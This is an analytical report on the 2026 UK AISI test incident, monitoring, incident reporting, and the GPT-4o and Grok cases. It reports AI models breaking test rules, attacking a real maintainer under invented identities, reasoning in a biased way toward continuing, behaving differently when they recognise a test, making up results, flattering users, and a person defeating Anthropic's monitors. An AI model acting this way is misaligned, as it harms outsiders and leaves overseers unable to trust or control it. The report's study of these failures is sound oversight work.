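AISI acknowledged that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also acknowledged that it had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and that some of the instructions contained an error that made the task look impossible without breaking the rules. Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route in seven of the ten runs with those instructions, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

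The timing makes the mistake harder to excuse. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. The next day, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) described AISI's own finding that all five models it had examined cheated on hacking tasks. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. Anyone running a hacking test with an open connection had good reason to pause it that week, even though cheating on a task is much less serious than deceiving a stranger.

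Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests on 23 July, but its account of the following days mentions notices only to Irregular and the affected organisations. An early warning to everyone testing its models might have led AISI to close the connection before the 25th.

### What the October reports found

AISI and Anthropic both published investigations on 23 October. AISI's researchers replayed the moment just before Mythos 5's attack on the software project, this time with everything simulated. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 attacked in every run. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

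The researchers also asked the model separately about the same situation. The more information they added, the more often it answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person, but its behaviour did not change. Five other models often showed a similar gap, and only Opus 5.5 did not. Testing a model by interviewing it can therefore miss bad behaviour. The bank's testers, for example, could get sensible answers about how to treat conflicting documents from an assistant that ignores the conflict when a customer asks.

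Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engages in "motivated reasoning", which is similar to what Anthropic calls "biased reasoning". Its invalid arguments always favoured continuing, and it produced more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the training records to confirm it.

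Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the model's use of invented identities "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests improved training as a reason, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were careful because they recognised a test. AISI's caution seems right, because nobody has yet separated the two explanations.

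### How developer and tester divided the blame

Neither organisation blamed the other entirely. AISI conceded that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, but also pointed to the model's persistence. Anthropic's first statement was mostly about testing. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about evaluating capable agents safely. By the end of August, Anthropic was attributing its own incidents and AISI's to failures of operational security as well as faults in the model.

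The test results support attributing the behaviour to both the model and the open connection. Mythos 5 could not have reached the maintainer if the connection had been closed. But the open connection was not enough by itself, since the five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took no unsanctioned action in a combined 44 runs. Some of those five may have behaved well only because they were less capable.

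Each organisation began fixing what it controlled. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has closed off internet access in this kind of exercise, begun building live monitoring, and searched about 40,000 older test records for similar behaviour. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. That is the right standard for a tester, whose job is to handle models that nobody yet understands, but the developer remains responsible for the model's behaviour because customers will use it in places without such protection.

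Their politeness is weak evidence that the division is fair, because AISI needs Anthropic's models and Anthropic benefits from a government body's scrutiny. Both have asked METR for an independent review. METR has an initial eight weeks to review the incidents at Irregular, far longer than the six days its staff had at OpenAI, and it is allowed to hear confidential information from Anthropic's employees.

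### What Anthropic now requires of testing partners

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and has since resumed them under new conditions. It asks every organisation that tests such models with weakened safeguards to commit to these practices, which Anthropic says it follows too:

- Run the test in isolation with no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation.
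- Have the model look for ways out of the test environment beforehand, under close human supervision.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- State what is in and out of bounds, as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a description ("You do not have internet access").
- Monitor each run live, and end it if the model goes out of bounds.

Checking the connection would have prevented the incidents at Irregular. Confirming that the task had a solution would have caught the faulty instructions at AISI, though Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Written limits are the weakest of the five measures, judging by the three runs in which the model attacked despite a written instruction not to.

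A sealed test may understate what a model can do, because a real attacker has internet access. Anthropic will consider exceptions case by case, which gives a developer some say in how demanding an outside test of its own model can be. The rules are sensible, but it would be better if a body that does not sell the models set them.

### "As if the responsibility were ours alone"

Anthropic wrote in July that, in keeping with a blameless review, it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". The words "as if" mean that this was not an admission of fault or liability. It is a sensible approach to repairs, because when two companies could each have checked a connection, it stays open while they wait to settle whose job that was. Anthropic also had a great deal of control, since it chose Irregular, wrote the instructions, ran the models without their usual safeguards and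 could read the records afterwards.

The statement is less useful as a description of who should do what. Any other developer that buys Irregular's tests needs Irregular to change too. A month later Anthropic gave its partners a list of duties, which would make little sense if Anthropic alone were responsible. The statement also came when Anthropic was mostly blaming the arrangements. A company that sells models may find it easier to accept full responsibility for a badly configured test than to say that one of its models is reckless. The September report was the harder admission to make, and is better evidence of whether Anthropic takes responsibility for its models.

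### What a test before release can foresee

Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of any of this. The company had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. At that rate, three runs before release would have had a more than 99% chance of exposing the problem.

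Repeating the usual tests many more times would have been a poor way to find this behaviour, because the conditions that made it common were rare. In the original incidents, it appeared in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At AISI, where the internet was open throughout, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%. The lower rate could easily mislead readers into thinking that no reasonable amount of testing would catch the behaviour.

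Anthropic also had some warning, because it had described milder forms of both faults in earlier models. One of those models justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. By Thompson's standard for executives, Anthropic could have foreseen trouble of this kind, if not its severity. This is easier to see in hindsight, since a developer can think of thousands of odd situations and has to choose which to build tests for. Anthropic added a test for this one only after the incidents.

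Some faults would escape even an imaginative tester. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that an earlier Anthropic model's most worrying behaviour appeared only after a 24-hour review, during monitored use inside the company. Long tasks on a live network are hard to reproduce in a day. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o passed its tests but had to be withdrawn. UK AISI warns that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when confident of success, and that the institute's tests could miss this.

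Test results are becoming harder to trust because models can recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 treated its situation as a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, in 43% of Anthropic's audit records, compared with 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic published that figure itself, but cheema complains that the company gave little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. If it makes a model more careful, the audits understate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

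Testing before release can therefore reveal much about a model's general tendencies. A developer can look for them under varied conditions, and once it has seen a mild form of one, it has little excuse for not testing under harsher conditions. Testing can do little to reveal problems that depend on facts that do not exist yet, such as the bank's new charges in January.

The bank can run its own tests before it launches the assistant, and should repeat them whenever the charges, the documents or the model change. The tests would still cover only the questions staff think of, and customers will ask others.

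## Who can detect it: monitoring and incident reports

The bank had a record of the mortgage conversation as soon as it ended. But a record helps only if someone who knows the right answer reads it, and that person may not work for the company that holds the record.

### What each party can see

A model developer can see patterns across its customers. If assistants at 300 firms all give definite answers when their source documents conflict, each firm sees a few odd replies, while the developer could recognise a single fault in its model. But the developer has little context about each firm, and would not have known that this bank's charge had changed in January.

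Some faults are visible without context because the assistant contradicts itself. OpenAI has used a model to judge users' conversations automatically. In one, the assistant repeatedly promised to finish some work in the background and gave times when it would be ready. The user waited for hours before the assistant admitted that it could not do the work. The judge inferred the falsehood from the conflict between these statements. The mortgage conversation contained no such conflict, so a judge of this kind would probably have passed it.

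The bank knows its charges and receives the complaints, but it cannot tell whether other banks have had the same problem, or whether the model or the fine-tuning caused it. If it treats each complaint as a one-off, it may never look into either question.

Other harms don't show up in the conversation. The customer repaid the mortgage after her chat had ended, and her husband never took part in the chat. The Munich publishers had to tell Google about its false summary themselves. Complaints are therefore part of monitoring, and if a company sends them to a customer service team with no link to its engineers, the engineers miss some of the best evidence.

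Privacy further limits what the developer can see. Many businesses don't want a supplier to store their customers' conversations, and some buy a service with *zero data retention*, under which the developer agrees not to keep them. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for firms that build on its models, warns that alerts about such conversations may not explain what triggered them. The firm then has to work out from its own records what looked wrong. The monitoring system also does not cover requests sent through one widely used way of connecting to the model, although other safety checks still apply to them.

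A bank that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines gets the most privacy, and the developer ordinarily sees nothing. The bank then has to do all the monitoring, and nobody will notice a pattern across many such banks unless the banks report problems to the developer. These arrangements are reasonable, but under the Berkeley rule the duty falls on whoever has the information, so a customer that keeps its records from the developer should expect to do more of the detecting.

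### From a log entry to a warning

Suppose the bank turns its assistant into an agent that can move money between a customer's own accounts. A customer asks what would happen if she moved her savings into a fixed-term account, and the agent moves them.

Detecting incidents first requires keeping logs. Anthropic could search for further incidents only because it had kept its old records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers and deployers keep records of an agent's activity, documents describing how the system works, and information about the tools it uses, and give them to investigators on request. The activity records would include the agent's written reasoning, which public incident databases usually lack because companies may consider it sensitive.

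Investigators need all this because the same transfer could have several causes:

- The agent may have misread the question, which Ezell and colleagues call a *cognitive error*.
- A tool labelled as a preview may have made a real transfer, which is a *contextual factor*.
- Training may have rewarded the model for completing tasks it should have asked about, which is a *system factor*.

The bank or the software firm could relabel the tool, but only the developer could change the model's training. A log that recorded only the transfer would not show who needed to make the repair.

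Nobody can read every log, so automated systems help by flagging possible problems. OpenAI's system for customers reviews an agent's reasoning and actions in settings where a misunderstanding could do harm, such as deleting files or transferring sensitive data. It can stop some conversations, but it reviews actions after they happen, so an agent may already have moved someone's savings.

How a developer trains a model also affects what a monitor can find. Ezell and colleagues cite research finding that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. A developer that trains a model this way could therefore make its customers' monitoring less effective.

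A person then has to review the flag. OpenAI tells customers that a flag does not prove that the agent disobeyed anyone. It advises them to have the user or the person responsible for the task compare the agent's actions with what they wanted. This is sensible, because the customer knows best whether she wanted a transfer or only an answer.

If the reviewer confirms the problem, a report must reach someone with the authority to stop the agent making transfers. OpenAI's process failed at this step in June, when its test continued after a real alert.

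Finally, the bank should warn its customer and the software firm, and the firm should warn the model developer and every other bank that uses the agent. OpenAI can alert its own customers, but each has to set up a system to receive the alerts and then use an identification number to fetch the details. For some kinds of request, OpenAI monitors the conversation but cannot stop it automatically. If OpenAI's customer has not set up alerts, OpenAI's system could flag one of these conversations without anyone at the bank finding out.

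### Ten million sessions

Harmful sessions are rare, which makes them hard to find even with a good monitor. Suppose customers run 10 million sessions, 100 of which are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would raise 90 correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so only about 1 alert in 112 would be correct. It would also miss 10 harmful sessions.

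The monitor is still very useful. Someone who read 10,090 randomly chosen sessions would probably find no harmful ones, since the expected number is 0.1. The table compares ways to improve on the monitor's result.

| Change | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10,000 | 1 in 112 |
| Catch 99% of harmful sessions instead of 90% | 99 | 10,000 | 1 in 102 |
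| Wrongly flag 0.01% of the rest instead of 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| Add a second monitor that passes on 90% of real alerts and 5% of false ones | 81 | 500 | 1 in 7 |

The reviewers' workload depends heavily on the number of false alarms and barely on how many harmful sessions are caught. The second monitor loses nine more real cases, and it would do worse if it shared the first one's blind spots, as two copies of the same model might.

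False-alarm rates well below 0.1% seem possible. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking the agents, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. Even if the total was only 20 million runs, that is one moderate alert in 20,000 runs, compared with about one in 1,000 sessions in the example.

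A low number of alerts is reassuring only if the monitor misses little. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so the comparison cannot reveal a problem that both they and the monitor missed.

If each alert takes ten minutes to read and a reviewer costs $60 an hour, reading all 10,090 alerts takes about 1,680 hours and costs about $101,000, or roughly $1,100 for each real case. That would be worth paying to catch losses like the couple's £3,800, provided the bank could then put them right, but not to catch errors that cost people $20.

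The developer could read all the alerts, but its staff often could not tell an unwanted transfer from a wanted one. The banks could check their own alerts against their customers' accounts. If the 10 million sessions were one day's traffic at 2,500 banks, with 4,000 conversations each, each bank would receive about four alerts a day, which one clerk could check in 40 minutes.

She would see a real alert about once every four weeks. After a month of false alarms she might well stop reading carefully, as Uber's operator stopped watching the road. No bank would see the pattern across all 2,500 either, unless each bank told the developer which alerts had been real.

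Only the developer, which runs the monitor, can make it more accurate, and it has little reason to do so if the banks pay for all the reading. It would be better for the developer to pay for the automated filtering and for each bank to read the alerts about its own customers and send back its verdicts. The contract could also make the developer pay for review once false alarms exceed an agreed number.

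### Checks on the monitors

A monitor that someone forgot to switch on raises no alerts, so it can look the same as one with nothing to find. Between May 2025 and April 2026, filters that Anthropic had built to stop its models helping with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company disclosed the gap in August. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers blocking measures like these separately from monitoring after the fact, but someone should regularly check both by sending through a test case that ought to trigger them and making sure that it does.

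METR examined monitoring at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. The report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents had exceeded their permissions, made up results and tried to hide what they had done.

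METR's *Progress Report* (2026) drew its 44 incidents from companies' published documents, from what companies told METR privately and from METR's own tests. A company that searched harder or was more open would have contributed more of them, so the count is not a failure rate. It does show that such behaviour was not confined to one careless company.

METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that its quality varied. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving model and defeated the company's monitors with modest effort. METR still thought that current models would find this very hard, because they have to write out their reasoning to solve difficult problems. If the monitors had been able to read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the researcher almost at once. METR's argument applies only while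 models reason in words that a monitor can read.

METR also concluded that agents could plausibly start a small operation without their company's knowledge, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. However, a company investigates only after somebody suspects something, and OpenAI's staff had several warnings before July that they did not recognise as warnings.

METR's October review, by Jurkovic and colleagues, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misbehaviour was low. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from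 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The review's unfavourable verdict is more credible than a favourable one would have been, because the reviewers relied on Anthropic's own account and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. The review also gives outsiders a reason to discount what companies publish about their own monitoring, since what Anthropic published made its monitoring look better than it was.

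春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to the same report.

### What companies tell their investors

METR staff don't work inside most companies, so the public has to rely on what those companies disclose. Companies listed on American stock markets must tell investors about any risk a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared these disclosures with AI incidents recorded in three public databases. For 1,901 incidents, they could check what a company involved had disclosed both before and after the incident.

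The first step was to identify the companies involved. A language model read each incident's record and the news articles it cited, then picked out the provider and the deployer using the EU AI Act's definitions, which don't count someone who uses an AI system privately as a deployer. A human checked 100 incidents, and a second model independently repeated a tenth of the work. The two models agreed more consistently on the provider than on the deployer.

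The databases' own labels would have been a poor substitute for the roles Allmendinger and colleagues assigned. When hackers tricked Meta's support assistant into letting them take over Instagram accounts, one database listed the hackers as deployers alongside Meta. Allmendinger and colleagues counted Meta as both provider and deployer.

In the bank's case, the software firm would be the provider, the bank the deployer and the model developer an *upstream provider*, which supplies a component of someone else's system. The main analysis left out upstream providers. Including them added 53 incidents and hardly changed the results. Upstream providers may still contribute to more incidents than these figures show, because news reports may not mention whose model a product uses, and the study did not cover OpenAI or other private companies.

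For half of the 1,901 incidents, the companies involved disclosed the relevant type of risk neither beforehand nor in their next filing. They disclosed it for 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false information, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it.

Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). They also seldom seemed to learn from incidents. Of the 972 times a company started to disclose a type of risk, only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type involving the same company. Most came after the release of ChatGPT, when many people were discussing such risks.

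Companies had disclosed the relevant risk in advance for 58% of the incidents in which they had provided the system, but for only 24% of those in which they had merely deployed it. This may be because deployers rely on general warnings about defective products, which can miss risks specific to AI. The low rate among deployers is worrying for any scheme that relies on them to report what they see, although telling investors about a risk is different from noticing an incident.

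The cases in the study are not necessarily breaches of the rules. The couple's £3,800, for example, would not matter to a large bank's investors, so the bank would have no duty to mention it. The databases also depend on news coverage, which often comes late. The median gap between the start of the harm and its entry in a database was 117 days in the records that gave both dates.

Publicity can still change behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

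### Who must report, to whom and how fast

Some AI companies have to tell a public authority about the most serious incidents.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | The system provider | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days at most; 10 after a death; 2 for widespread harm or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
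| EU AI Act and Code of Practice, models with systemic risk | The model developer | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the voluntary Code, depending on the harm |
| California's SB 53 | The developer of a model above the law's computing threshold | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

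If a deployer of a high-risk system in the EU identifies a serious incident, it must also tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities. The first report therefore comes from the party most likely to see the harm.

The deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, not when the incident happens. A company that monitors badly can therefore report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline. Regulators could reduce this advantage by asking when the relevant alert first appeared in the company's records.

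Little of what the companies report will reach the public. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that reports about high-risk systems in the EU go only to the authorities. California will publish an annual summary without names, starting in 2027. Its law also lets members of the public report incidents, so a victim such as Hugging Face does not have to wait for the developer to do so.

SB 53 sets high thresholds, covering four kinds of incident: death or injury after a model is stolen, death or injury after loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. California said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, had earlier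 proposed a broader bill, and he thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto it. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law after the incident, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

This is a serious gap in a law meant to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and gives public bodies information to check them. It adds that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to sort it. If the state lowered the threshold, it would receive reports of incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but also of many trivial ones, and its staff would face the same problem as the clerk with her false alarms.

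An incident report is also only the start of an inquiry. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators of the worst incidents to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that shorter investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

### Near misses and protection from blame

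Aviation authorities also collect reports of *near misses*, events that could easily have caused harm but did not. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots had not received the warning.

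The US aviation regulator set up a national reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names before it shares what it learns. A pilot who reports an accidental breach of the rules within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the scheme does not protect anyone who commits a crime or causes an accident.

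The most striking evidence that protection increases reporting comes from Denmark. In 2001 it passed a law that protected aviation staff from punishment for mistakes they reported and kept their reports confidential. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 980 reports in the following year, compared with 15 the year before. The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection may not explain the whole increase, and a rise in reports does not prove that flying became safer. But the size of the increase suggests that controllers had previously left many incidents unreported.

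AI has nothing comparable on a national scale. Ezell and colleagues note that aviation investigators also sort causes into standard categories, from an individual's error to the organisation's practices, which lets them find patterns across many reports. Today's AI incident databases rarely contain enough detail to do the same for AI.

The main difficulty in copying aviation's reporting schemes is deciding whom to protect. They mostly shield individuals, and a pilot has a strong personal reason to want safer flights. An AI company has to consider legal risk and competition. California's complaint against OpenAI draws on the company's own published account, and other companies may conclude that they should publish less. But if reporting an incident gave a company immunity, it would owe nothing to the people it had harmed.

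A workable scheme would protect the clerk, the engineer and the on-call employee from punishment for honest reports, and would bar courts from using a company's near-miss report against it. It would cover only events that harmed nobody, leave victims free to prove their claims with other evidence, and send the reports to a body with no power to fine anyone. In late May, OpenAI's staff saw an agent going online without permission. Under such a scheme, a short report without names could have reached other organisations that run hacking tests, including UK AISI, about two months before AISI's own incident. AISI might not have acted on it, since it left its own test's internet connection open even after OpenAI's public announcement about Hugging Face.

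## Who can stop and repair it: mitigation after release

Suppose the bank learns that its agent moved a customer's savings when she had only asked a question. Within minutes, the bank can take away the agent's permission to make transfers. The software firm can add a screen on which the customer confirms each transfer, and the model developer can train the model to ask before it acts. The bank also has to move the savings back to the old account, since none of these steps does that.

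### The available repairs

The speeds in this table are rough, and the first two rows assume that the developer runs the model on its own computers.

| Repair | Who can make it | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version of the model | Model developer | About a day | Every product that uses the model | Users lose the new version's improvements |
| Retrain the model | Model developer | Weeks or months | Every product that uses the model | New faults; products built around the old behaviour may break |
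| Change filters or instructions | Model developer or system provider | Hours | One product or a family of products | Some harmless requests fail; the model's tendency remains |
| Limit permissions or require human approval | System provider or deployer | Minutes to days | One product or organisation | Slower work; approvers may stop reading |
| Stop using the system | Deployer or user | Minutes | One organisation or person | Somebody else has to do the work |

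Switching a system off is quick only if something can replace it. The bank's assistant handles 4,000 conversations a day. If one employee can handle 40, the bank would need 100 people to take over, and it may have kept only 20. But if 200 of the conversations mention a charge, five people could answer those while the assistant dealt with the rest. A bank that has prepared for a partial shutdown can act sooner, because it doesn't have to choose between leaving a known fault in place and stopping the whole service.

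A developer can rarely limit a fix to one deployment. If it trains its model to mention every conflict between documents, the bank's customers get better answers, but a firm that uses the same model to sort invoices may have software that cannot read the longer replies.

Users can protect themselves by stopping, but not other people. The Munich publishers had no way to switch off Google's summary of their business.

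### The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI used two of these repairs within three days. An update had made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

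*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains the failure in more detail. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately. One change based part of the model's training reward on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

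Automated tests before release generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. Expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model, came closest to noticing the problem. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody called it sycophancy.

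OpenAI then had to weigh the testers' unease against the good results, and it released the update. It writes that "we decided to launch", without naming the person or committee that made the decision, and calls it "the wrong call".

The testers had relevant knowledge but apparently no authority to decide on the release. The tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, while OpenAI mainly used tests that looked for faults such as invented facts to track progress. This supports the view that the mistake came from how the release process was designed. But whoever approved the release knew about the testers' concern and overrode it. The mistake is easier to excuse than OpenAI's restart of hacking tests in July 2026, because here the warning was vague and most of the evidence favoured going ahead.

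OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. Some users therefore had the update for about five days.

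OpenAI could act this fast because it still had an earlier version to restore and didn't need to understand the fault first. Restoring an earlier version would not have worked if they had all shared the fault.

OpenAI promised to change its approval rules so that staff would have to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. They could block a launch over faults such as deception or a bad personality, even if they could not measure the fault precisely and the user trial looked good. OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy, try some updates on volunteers first, and announce even small changes and their known limitations.

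Under these rules a tester's unease counts for more, but OpenAI did not say how much unease is enough or who settles a disagreement. Caution should cause only modest delays. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so holding each one back for a week would have added up to five weeks of delay.

### The sexualised images made with Grok

OpenAI accepted that the flattery was its own fault. When users misused the chatbot Grok, Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, put much more emphasis on the users' responsibility. People can use Grok through its own app, its website or the social network X, which Musk also controls. Around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit pictures posted on the network, and many used it to undress the people in them without their consent.

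The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) cites this estimate and describes what the companies did next. Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that fights online sexual abuse, brought the case.

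| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What others found later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Stronger filters against sexualised images of children | In March, Offlimits said that Grok did not check the age of people in pictures |
| 9 January | Only paying users can generate images | In March, Offlimits said that a free account still worked |
| 14 January | Grok's account on X stops editing real people into revealing clothing | Two days later, *The Guardian* reported that it could still turn photographs of clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis |
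| 20 January | Tighter limits on images of real people, on X and on Grok's website | On 9 March, Offlimits made a video of a real man undressing, and Grok did not check whether he had consented |

These tests show that the restrictions could fail, but not how often. The Center's count stopped on 8 January, the day before the limit to paying users took effect, so it doesn't show how far the number of images fell. Restrictions on new images also don't remove old ones. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described images that were still online.

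xAI has published figures of its own. It says it has suspended more than 52,000 accounts and sent more than 73,000 reports to the American centre for missing and exploited children, leading to nearly 250 arrests in 2026, according to The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (2026). These figures count the abuse that xAI caught, and nobody can work out from them how much it missed.

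The figures come from a lawsuit xAI filed in July against a user, a South Carolina man whom police had already arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. xAI alleges that he opened accounts under false names and kept rewording his requests after Grok refused them. He had not publicly responded when the suit became known. In the complaint, xAI calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control" (Tech Brew, *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*, 2026). Musk made a similar point in January, writing that Grok "does not spontaneously generate images" (quoted by HODL FM, 2026).

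Anyone who does what xAI alleges is to blame, and no safeguard will stop every determined person. But the argument explains one persistent offender much better than it explains 3 million images in 11 days, which suggests that many users met little resistance. Suspending an account also comes too late to protect the person in the picture, who may never have used Grok.

Critics say that the design invited the abuse. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm suing xAI on behalf of victims, alleges that the company's instructions told Grok to assume "good intent" when users wrote words such as "teenage" or "girl". This allegation has not yet been proven. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She also found that X's three annual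 risk reports to the EU, which are public, never assessed Grok.

### What courts and regulators have done about Grok

According to Jahangir (2026), Offlimits went to court because it thought regulators were too slow. The companies told the judge that they too wanted to stop such images and had taken effective measures. The judge was not convinced, partly because the companies argued that nobody could guarantee complete compliance, and partly because the January measures apparently did not cover Grok's separate app.

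On 26 March, the court banned Grok from undressing Dutch residents in images without their explicit consent, and from producing child abuse images in the Netherlands. It also barred X from offering Grok while Grok breaks the ban. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) explains that the court recognised that users write the requests, but held that the companies must prevent unlawful results. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026), which won the case, argues that the order has worldwide effect. This follows from how Grok works, because it does not check where the people in pictures live and so cannot protect only Dutch residents.

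Minnesota went further and banned services that let users make such images. Its law, which carries fines of $500,000, took effect on 1 August, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI argues that the law restricts free speech. Klasfeld reports in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (2026) that a federal judge refused in September to suspend the law while the case continues, and called the ban on providing the tools "a direct response to the unique harms" of the technology.

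Regulators in Britain and the EU have taken longer. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January. In February it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). It can therefore examine how X handled the images, but not how xAI trained the model that made them. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) states that the regulator narrowed the case on 14 October to X's duties on illegal content. It had not yet issued a provisional finding. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

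The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January, and Vergnolle was still waiting for the result on 3 December. An EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect that week. She questions whether Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce its existing ones.

Offlimits won its order five weeks after filing, while both regulators had been investigating for at least nine months without a decision. The comparison is a little unfair because a temporary order requires less proof than a fine, but the order is more useful to people whose pictures are circulating now.

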